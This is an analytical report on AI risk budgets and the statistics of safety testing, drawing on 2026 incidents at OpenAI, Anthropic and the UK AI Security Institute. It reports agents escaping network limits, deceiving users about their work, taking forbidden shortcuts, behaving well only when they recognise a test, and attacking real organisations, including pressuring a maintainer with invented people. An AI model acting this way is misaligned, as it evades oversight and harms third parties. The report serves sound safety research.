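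On 20 September, an agent in a training run used a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. If the 30-minute rule applied to this run, OpenAI stopped it more than an hour and a half late.

That rule required OpenAI to pause only the affected activity, but the company then chose to halt training and evaluation of all its most capable models until 1 October. It also added blocks in two independent layers. Within the same fortnight, it had been slower to act than its written limit required.

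Late in September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, that the model had performed worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also exceeded its authorised scope, proceeding without permission and sometimes turning to outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

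The comparison with GPT-6 Astra resembles a rule that a new model must be no worse than the last, but OpenAI had not published such a rule or said how large a decline would block a release. OpenAI has also described the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra in different ways. Chief executive Sam Altman called it part of the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users. In November, OpenAI cited the model as an example of holding back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether the model failed a safety standard or was simply a disappointing product.

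OpenAI probably also gave up less by this decision than it seemed to. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and the company hoped to train future models from the same base. A harder test would be a model that narrowly failed when the company had nothing else to sell.

Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the company said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents. By Anthropic's account, then, no breached limit forced the delay.

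### Rule against discretion

Defenders of discretion can make a good argument from these cases. OpenAI took a valued model offline, stopped its most important training for 11 days and cancelled a release, all without a numerical limit on outcomes. Anthropic had a written commitment to pause and changed it. A rule that its author can rewrite offers little protection when it becomes hard to follow, and it may reassure people who would otherwise watch more closely.

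Advocates of rules can answer that the rewriting was at least visible. Reporters could compare Anthropic's old pledge with the new one and say what had changed, which they could not do with an unwritten limit. The public record of discretion is also incomplete, and it makes discretion look better than it is, because companies have more reason to announce that they held a model back than that they released one half the safety team opposed.

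The lack of a limit also makes it harder to hold a company to account. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". If OpenAI had published a limit, a court could at least compare the 80 incidents with what the company had said it would tolerate.

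There is also disagreement about what the limit should be. Mowshowitz quotes the security researcher Sean Heelan, who thinks developers should train models only if they can guarantee not to interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, and that any difficulty in giving this guarantee is the developer's problem. Mowshowitz would accept some expected interference if OpenAI could afford the damage and paid for it, but not if the damage might be unbounded. This is close to the division between an allowance for repairable failures and a limit of zero for irreparable ones. He also wants OpenAI to count an incident as soon as a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard prevents it. The coding agent's budget counts precursors in the same way.

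A fixed rule can also be too lax, and a company that follows it perfectly may have promised very little. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the first version of the policy, initially praised OpenAI for tying its decisions to risk assessments "in a prespecified way". It then withdrew most of the praise and expressed hope that OpenAI would lower the thresholds.

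Competition makes it harder for any company to keep a strict limit alone. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it called for common standards on 30 November. Under those standards, developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before building models above agreed capability levels. The first level would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

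OpenAI suggested measuring ability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, and OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits. These difficulties support the developers' claim that good numbers are hard to find, but they concern measures of ability, and it is much easier to count how often a coding agent destroys data.

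Much of the dispute goes away if a breach of the limit always blocks the next step, while a clean record allows it only if nobody has found another reason to stop. OpenAI could then hold back a model like GPT-6.1 Astra even if it had passed every numerical test, but could not release one that had failed. This answers the objection that the count may miss some dangers. A good system could still be blocked through bad luck, and developers would still have to choose the number. A company could also rewrite the limit, so somebody outside the company needs to be able to see whether it kept to the limit.

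### What the outside assessors may examine and publish

In September, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on accounts by ITPro, Mowshowitz and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
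|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports, from which OpenAI may request redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
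| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings to be public |

Apollo's terms with OpenAI limit what its public report may contain. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish something it learned from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

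Critics say that this falls well short of what an employee can see. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argue that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to.

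OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Assessors still get considerable access, including to unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. With that material, they could find severe failures that OpenAI's own tests had missed.

Mowshowitz objects that none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could report that a model sometimes deceives users without learning what rate of deception OpenAI had decided to accept, or whether it had decided on one. Transluce may come closer to checking this in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks. OpenAI plans to give Transluce information on how test results inform release decisions.

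## How much a clean test record shows about rare, severe outcomes

After 300 clean episodes, the coding agent could still have a failure rate as high as about 1 in 100. At 10,000 tasks a month, that rate would produce about 1,000 high-severity outcomes in ten months. To lower the upper confidence bound to 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 clean episodes. Even then, the agent could cause about one severe outcome every ten months.

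The agent may be much safer than its bound of 1 in 100, but showing this would require more testing or some other kind of evidence.

### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers ran into this problem when software began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior opinion about a system should expect after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

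t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half. Someone who knows only that the coding agent has completed 300 clean episodes should therefore give even odds that the next 300 will be clean too. The chance that a month of 10,000 tasks will be clean is about 3%. The system must run for a billion hours without a failure before there is an even chance that it will run for another billion without one.

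Aviation has good reason for its limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. An aircraft has many critical systems, and Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system that only just meets this limit has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a single test unit would run for 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 units running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

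Fixing faults as testing finds them doesn't remove the limits on what testing can show about rare failures. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a command and control system. After its 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the expected average time to the next failure. After the 130th, it was 70 times. In another set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule that out seems to be another long period without failures.

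The best-known modern version of the argument is about self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculate in *Driving to Safety* that autonomous cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, 32 times as many.

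Less severe events are much easier to test for because they are more common. Human drivers cause about 70 times as many reported injuries as deaths, so a few million miles could show that a self-driving car injures people no more often than a human driver does. This supports counting less severe events in a risk budget as precursors to disasters, as long as an agent that causes few of them also causes few disasters.

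An AI developer can cheaply run many copies of an agent, while an aircraft maker can rarely afford more than ten test units. If an episode takes 20 minutes, 1,000 copies of the coding agent could finish 300,000 episodes in about four days. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can demonstrate very low failure rates if a system receives few inputs and a tester can run through them quickly. For a system that handles one input a month, such testing would take only 16 days at a tenth of a second per test. But they warn that the tester must also decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

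For the coding agent, this checking would probably be the main obstacle. If each record runs to 100,000 tokens, 300,000 episodes produce 30 billion tokens for software and reviewers to search. The test team also has to write 300,000 different tasks, because repeated tasks count for less. A well-funded developer could perhaps manage the 30,000 clean episodes that a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires, but a limit of 1 in a billion would require 3 billion.

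According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software, but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### What earlier evidence can add

Developers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have verified part of its code or run it in simulation. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much road testing such evidence could replace.

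An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts with a curve showing how likely the assessor thinks each possible failure rate is. When the tests produce no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of this curve, and nobody can defend every part of it. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs they can justify, and the analysis uses whichever curve fits those beliefs and gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

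In the vehicle example, the manufacturer aims to build a car 100 times safer than a human driver. Before road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets this goal. The claim to be demonstrated is only that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

With no deaths in testing, the most pessimistic curve puts 90% of the probability exactly at the manufacturer's goal and the remaining 10% just above the human death rate. A car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to detect, because testing would soon expose a far more dangerous one.

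The calculation then takes three steps:

- Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the car is safe enough. The required 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the clean miles have to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1.
- If p is the limit per mile and g is the goal per mile, n clean miles multiply the odds by about e^(n(p − g)).
- Solving for n gives ln(2.1)/(p − g), which is 69 million miles.

The assessor's initial confidence therefore reduces the required 275 million miles by three quarters. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million miles. The table also shows the same calculation for even odds and for the coding agent.

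| Confidence before testing that the rate is 100 times below the limit | Miles without a death to match human drivers | Clean episodes for a limit of 1 in 100 | Clean episodes for a limit of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 76 | about 75,000 |
| 50% | 273 million | 296 | about 297,000 |
| 10% | 476 million | 517 | about 519,000 |

Starting from even odds, the method requires almost exactly as much testing as the classical calculation. With strong prior confidence, it takes very little testing to show that the coding agent meets its 1-in-100 limit, but a limit of 1 in 100,000 still requires 75,000 clean episodes.

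With prior confidence of this kind, no number of clean miles can support a claim that the car is safer than the manufacturer's goal, because the assessor has expressed no belief about rates below that goal.

A single failure can also greatly increase the amount of testing needed. Suppose the limit is about four deaths per billion miles and one person dies during testing. The assessor with 90% prior confidence now needs 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for an ordinary Bayesian analysis that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. After the death, the most pessimistic assumption becomes that a safe car would almost never have had the accident, which makes the death strong evidence that the car isn't safe.

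Zhao and colleagues extend the method to new versions of a system. Suppose the manufacturer updates the software after the car has driven its 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, no more miles are necessary. If the assessor is 99% confident, the new version has to drive another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it has to drive 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed, because the assessor's 90% confidence in meeting the goal applied only to the old version.

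The specimen budget for the coding agent doesn't need this calculation because it treats every change as a new version and restarts the count. That wastes evidence when the change is trivial. But a developer who wants to keep counting the old episodes has to justify being almost certain that the update did no harm, which is difficult after retraining the model.

### Where the prior confidence would come from

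Zhao and colleagues expect much of the confidence in a car to come from simple safety systems that don't use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. The closest equivalent for the coding agent is the software that controls its permissions. If a few hundred lines of ordinary code block every command to delete protected data, a reviewer can check those lines without understanding the model. That check gives no confidence about harms the code doesn't cover, such as a password copied into a log file.

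The developer's past record is another possible source of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula for someone who starts with no opinion about a development method. After n successes in n attempts, the expected chance that the next product will also succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company would therefore need eight earlier agents that all met the goal to justify 90% confidence in a ninth.

Eight agents would be a long history in this field, and the company would also have to show that each one's true failure rate was 100 times below the limit. The formula also assumes that the new agent resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar software products are. The problem is at least as bad for language models, because developers can't predict how a new round of training will change a model's behaviour.

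Mechanical engineers can gain confidence by building in a margin, because a bridge that holds twice the normal load will almost certainly hold the normal load. A margin gives less confidence in software, whose failures tend to come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress. An agent might handle a hundred hostile instructions correctly and then delete a folder because the folder's name contained a space.

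Setting the prior confidence also creates a conflict of interest, because the developer usually knows the most about the system but benefits from a higher figure. Raising it from 10% to 90% cuts the required testing by a factor of almost seven. A company that uses this method should have someone outside the development team set the figure, and should publish the figure and the reasons for it before the trial.

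Even well-founded confidence leaves a doubt that can outweigh everything else. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, split the risk from a new system into two parts:

risk ≤ (chance the safety claim is right × claimed rate) + (chance it is wrong × worst plausible rate).

Suppose engineers claim a failure rate of 1 in a billion and are 99% confident in it. If they are wrong, the rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. Taking both possibilities into account, the risk of failure on the next use is up to about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate. Almost all of that risk comes from the 1% chance that the engineers are wrong, so proving an even lower rate with the same 99% confidence would barely reduce it.

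A clean operating record only slowly reduces doubt about a system's accident rate. An assessor who starts with 80% confidence in a rate of 1 in 100,000 uses needs to see about 1,000 uses without an accident before accepting a bound of 1 in 10,000.

### When episodes fail together

The calculations so far assume that episodes are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons to doubt this. Inputs that cause failures often resemble each other and arrive close together. One failure may corrupt a system's memory and cause others. Conditions may also get steadily harder, as they do for an aircraft flying into a storm.

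Such clustering makes a clean record much less informative, because a trial can easily fall between two clusters. Salako and Zhao use a model in which a system's chance of failing depends on whether it has just failed. The table shows this model's results for a coding agent that fails in 1% of episodes over the long run.

| How the agent's failures occur | Chance of 300 clean episodes |
|---|---|
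| Independently | 4.9% |
| In runs of two on average | 22% |
| In runs of five on average | 54% |
| In runs of fifty on average | 93% |

All four agents do the same amount of damage over time. If an agent's failures come in runs of five, the developer needs nearly 1,500 clean episodes in a row, instead of 300, to limit that agent's chance of passing to 5%.

A clean record can even count against a system. Salako and Zhao find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in a system may eventually become less confident as it keeps running without failing. This can happen because a fairly safe system whose rare failures are independent becomes less likely to avoid failure as the run gets longer, while a dangerous system whose failures are extremely clustered can avoid failure almost indefinitely. After a long enough run, the record may fit the dangerous system better.

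Resetting the sandbox after every episode stops one failure from causing the next, but it doesn't remove causes that many episodes share. If the 300 tasks come from only 15 codebases and severe failures depend entirely on the codebase, the upper bound on the severe failure rate is 18% instead of 1%. The test team can reduce this problem by drawing tasks from many projects, tools and authors, and should report how many of each it used so that outsiders can judge how much evidence the 300 episodes provide.

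### Harm that takes several steps

Some disasters require an agent to succeed at a series of difficult steps. To destroy a customer's data permanently, for example, the coding agent might have to find an administrator's password, log in to the live system, and delete the database and its backups. Testers will rarely see a model do all of this, so they often divide the task into milestones. They start the model at each milestone, as if it had already completed the earlier steps, and test whether it can reach the next one. Success is the dangerous outcome in these tests, so a clean record means that the model failed every attempt.

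Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study what a clean test record shows about an agent that can keep trying. They find that this depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. An agent that has to start over needs an unbroken run of successes, while one that keeps its progress only needs enough successes in total.

An agent attempts a four-step task in which each attempt at a step has a 1% chance of success. Its chance of finishing within 100 attempts is about one in a million if a failure sends it back to the start, and 1.8% if it keeps the steps it has completed.

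Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a test by Phuong and colleagues (2024) in which two early Gemini models tried a four-milestone task called "Implement paper". Each model failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues then ask how many more attempts a model could make while its chance of completing the whole task stays below 1 in 100.

At 97.5% confidence, the forty failures rule out any set of success rates that would produce such a record less than one time in 40. The most dangerous model they don't rule out succeeds 8.8% of the time at each milestone, since

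(1 − 0.088)⁴⁰ ≈ 1/40.

If each failure erases all progress, the model has to succeed four times in a row. The chance of this from any given starting point is 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. Such a run could start at B − 3 places in B attempts, so the chance of at least one is at most (B − 3) × 0.006%, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer calculation raises this limit to 185, because failed attempts use up some of the possible starting points.

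If the model keeps its progress between attempts, it needs only four successes in total. The chance of that is 0.8% after 10 attempts and passes 1% at the 11th, so the same record supports only 10 attempts. After 169 attempts, the model's chance of finishing would be more than 99.9%.

An attempt here means one try at one milestone. The testers made the same forty observations in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from how the task treats failure.

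The required testing differs even more when an agent can make many attempts. The next table shows how many failed test runs a developer needs to bound an agent's chance of completing a four-step task at 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts. The middle figure comes from the paper's approximate formula.

| What a failed attempt erases | Failed test runs needed |
|---|---|
| All progress | about 1,200 |
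| Progress since a checkpoint after the second step | about 31,000 |
| Nothing | about 16 million |

In practice, an agent's progress toward causing harm often carries over between sessions. A coding agent that finds a password and saves it in a notes file can use it in every later session. A company can make a clean record more informative by changing passwords often, deleting the agent's notes and starting each task in a fresh environment. These measures also make the harm less likely.

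The results also show that testers should divide most of their runs equally among the milestones in longer sections, where the agent can still lose its progress. Further testing of a short section that ends in a checkpoint adds little, because an agent will almost certainly get through it given enough attempts.

All of this depends on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that at every milestone, whatever has happened before, the model's chance of success in real use is no higher than its chance from the prepared starting point. The test doesn't check this assumption, which fails if the model learns from its mistakes. The calculation also fails if the model finds a route that skips a milestone. In a 2024 study, Højmark and colleagues report that milestone tests can understate how often models complete a whole task.

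Multiplying the success rates of an attack's steps can greatly understate the risk when a hidden cause affects every step. Suppose 1% of companies have a badly configured network on which both steps of a two-step attack always work, and both steps always fail on all other networks. Tests on randomly chosen networks would find a 1% success rate for each step. Multiplying these rates gives a 1-in-10,000 chance of completing the attack with one attempt at each step, but the true chance is 1%.

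Dividing the task into milestones doesn't help the tester without some assumption about how the steps depend on each other. Without one, a result by Bishop and Povyakalo that the paper cites puts the upper limit on the chance of one complete success at about 9% after the forty failures, instead of 0.006%. Milestone tests are therefore most convincing when the steps depend on different skills and different weaknesses in the system.

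### What each kind of limit can claim

If an agent completes 300 independent test episodes without destroying a database, the developer can report with 95% confidence that the failure rate in such episodes is below about 1%. That result doesn't show that the agent will never destroy a database.

The same record is too short to show that the agent will stay within an operating allowance. The coding agent's illustrative allowance of two serious incidents in 30 days works out to 1 in 5,000 tasks. The developer would need about 15,000 clean episodes to show in advance that the agent will stay within that rate. With 300, the developer can reasonably start the agent on work where mistakes are repairable, but has to rely on monitoring to find out whether the allowance is realistic.

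A developer that limits the estimated probability of harm can combine the clean record with other evidence, but it has to say how much each contributes. Suppose the developer is 90% confident before testing that the agent's failure rate is at most 1 in 10 million, and it wants to claim a rate below 1 in 100,000. Under the most pessimistic assumption about the remaining 10%, 300 clean episodes raise its confidence in that claim from 90% to 90.03%. Almost all of that confidence came from before the test, so it would be misleading to report the final figure as a test result.

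Failed milestone runs can help show that a model is below a capability threshold, but they don't prove that the model can't do the task. The developer should state how many attempts the evidence covers and whether the model keeps its progress between them. In the Gemini example, the claim would be "less than a 1% chance in 169 attempts" or "less than a 1% chance in 10 attempts".

In a safety case, a clean record is most useful for limiting how high the failure rate could be if the rest of the argument is wrong. Suppose the coding agent's developer is 99% confident that permissions and backups keep the rate of permanent data loss below one in a million tasks. If the developer takes the upper bound from 300 clean episodes as the worst plausible rate, the formula by Bishop and colleagues gives a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per task, or one loss a month. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because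 the bound itself holds only at 95% confidence. Strengthening the claim to one in a billion would barely change the risk, whereas 3,000 clean episodes instead of 300 would cut it to about 1 in 90,000.

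## Whether stress episodes stand for real deployment

The 1% bound from 300 clean episodes applies only to episodes like those in the trial. To apply it to customers' work, the developer has to assume that a high-severity outcome is no more likely in deployment than in testing. Every budget based on tests depends on this assumption, and running more episodes of the same kind doesn't test it.

### Why a trial can overstate or understate the risk

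Stress episodes should overstate the risk by design, and the gap can be large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models tried the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark with a forbidden shortcut available. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, went for the shortcut in 55.4% of attempts. When OpenAI replayed ordinary coding tasks from its own staff, its monitor flagged Sol for severe misbehaviour in only 0.135% of them. The two tests count different things, but using the first rate to forecast the second would have greatly overestimated it.

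Testers also often switch off the safeguards around a model to find out what the model itself would do. With those safeguards on, the deployed model may be unable to finish an attack that it completes in the test.

Other differences make a trial too lenient. The task pool leaves out situations the test team didn't think of, and episodes are usually short. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before using agents more widely inside the company. The most concerning behaviour appeared only after the review, in monitored internal use, and Anthropic found long runs across networks hard to test in 24 hours. If each of the coding agent's episodes lasts 20 minutes, the trial can't produce a failure that occurs only after the agent has accumulated notes and permissions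 for a week.

OpenAI noticed in internal testing that agents working for the same user communicated with each other, and none of the card's measurements cover this. A trial that runs 300 episodes in isolation would miss any failure that requires two agents.

A single test can both overstate and understate the risk in deployment. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two Astra models had taken control of a simulated company network in every completed run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had no human defenders, some Windows protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. All of this helped the attackers, but better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might have helped them further. A developer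 can't get a correction factor by adding up such differences.

### An agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test

Recognition of tests is the hardest of these problems, because it can defeat a trial of any size. Let q be the chance of a high-severity outcome when the agent believes its work is real, and let r be the share of test episodes that it recognises as tests. Suppose it never fails in an episode it recognises and never mistakes real work for a test. Its failure rate is then q in deployment but only (1 − r)q in the trial, so its chance of passing n independent episodes is

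(1 − (1 − r)q)ⁿ.

If the agent recognises every test, r is 1 and the chance of passing is 100% for every n. Such an agent could pass 300 episodes even if it would destroy a database in every real task.

The table shows what happens at lower rates of recognition. The middle column is for an agent that fails in 5% of real tasks.

| Share of tests recognised | Chance of passing "none in 300" | Upper bound on the deployment failure rate after a clean record |
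|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 1 in 5 million | 1% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 2% |
| 90% | 22% | 10% |
| 99% | 86% | 99% |
| 100% | 100% | None |

More testing can make up for partial recognition. If the agent recognises 90% of tests, 3,000 clean episodes bring the bound back to 1%.

But the table assumes that the agent is no more likely to recognise a dangerous episode as a test than a harmless one, and that may well be false. A password left in plain sight, for example, looks planted. Suppose 30 of the 300 episodes give the agent a real opportunity to cause severe harm, and it recognises exactly those 30. The overall recognition rate is only 10%, but the trial provides no evidence of how the agent would use such an opportunity when it doesn't recognise a test.

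An agent might take more care when a task resembles those it was penalised on in training, even if it isn't plotting anything.

### How often models recognise tests

Researchers usually measure recognition by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks that it may be in a test. OpenAI published the following rates in September 2026, including some from Apollo Research, one of its outside assessors.

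| Setting | Model | Share of runs with such remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Original records of coding work at OpenAI | Several | 0.76% |
| Replay of that work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Replay of that work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

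The first row is a useful baseline, because it shows that models sometimes suspect a test when the work is real.

Apollo tested Astra for deception and sabotage in six artificial environments. In one, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra produced no false labels. The rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate of false labels in those runs at 0.015%. But Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because Astra so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days for testing.

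The true recognition rates are probably higher, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to write anything incriminating. Hiding the signs of a test is also difficult. In April 2026, AISI described an open-source agent in a sandbox that identified AISI by name despite countermeasures and inferred who one of the human operators was.

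### AISI's tests of July and September 2026

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. Agents in a routine evaluation were acting against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI had run a cyber challenge 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions in total that AISI had not authorised. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

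The overall rate was 8%, but no single model had that rate. Dividing the runs by model gives:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 |

AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity, and given the agents live internet access so they could download tools. OpenAI adds that the instructions named some systems as out of scope but didn't explain how agents could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without leaving the permitted scope. The runs weren't independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left on GitHub.

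The 21% therefore doesn't estimate how often Mythos 5 would attack somebody while working for a customer, but it does show that the model could attack without being told to. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the attacks, because some agents also attacked when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

AISI then built a simulation based on such incidents. The agent faces a hard hacking challenge, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulate the internet, so the agent can't reach anything real. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that others rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

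The cyber classifiers were off in this test too, and OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour. Few customers would put the agent in such a situation. The result is weak evidence of how often the released product attacks anyone, but it suggests that OpenAI can't rely on Astra's training alone to keep it within scope.

Small changes to the test also affect the results a great deal. OpenAI reports a different result from AISI's work on Astra, 60 of 499 runs (12%), presumably from a different version of the test. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, the number fell to 2 of 500, a thirtyfold drop. Astra also often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A company whose staff answer such requests would probably see fewer attacks than one that leaves the agent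 unattended.

In OpenAI's test with the forbidden shortcut, also run without cyber safeguards, Astra never went for the shortcut, compared with 55.4% for Sol. A developer would prefer Astra based on OpenAI's tasks and Sol based on AISI's, and running more episodes would not resolve the disagreement. OpenAI built its test after the Hugging Face incident. It says it created no training tasks to target the test, although its training does penalise cheating in general. Astra's advantage was smaller in the replay of ordinary work, where it received about half as many severe flags as Sol. Astra may have improved most on failures that OpenAI already knew about.

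### Whether the model thought it was a simulation

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its September result. If Astra attacked only when it correctly judged the target to be fake, it might be harmless outside a test. In that case, Astra's awareness of the simulation would make the test overstate the risk rather than understate it.

Tests of Mythos 5 give a reason to doubt this defence. In a follow-up to the July incident, AISI gave the model a summary of its actions so far, edited to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful, then went ahead after wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. It never mistook a simulated target for a real one.

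Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. That rate is much higher than the 21% in AISI's runs because every replay started when the agent was already close to attacking. The 83% figure is useful for comparing models but would badly overstate the risk of a whole episode.

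### When the test itself does the harm

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 began in one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. Anthropic has since reviewed four incidents in which it told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet.

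Testing therefore needs its own risk budget. In an earlier example, a destructive command was 1,000 times as likely in a stress episode as it was in ordinary work. If the sandbox lets commands reach real systems, 300 such episodes are as dangerous as 300,000 ordinary tasks, which is two and a half years of the coding agent's normal workload.

A testing budget could allow no contact with outside systems that the test team has not approved. A breach would stop all tests of that model until the team had repaired the containment. AISI did something similar when it discovered the July activity, ending every run within an hour. But the activity had gone undetected since 25 July because AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation. It now plans to add such monitoring, require a justification for internet access and check that each task has a legitimate solution.

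AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit this judgment quickly enough as models improved. A testing budget should therefore expire with each new model. Tighter containment has a drawback, though, because an agent that notices it is cut off from the internet has one more clue that it is in a test.

### Whether precursors predict harm

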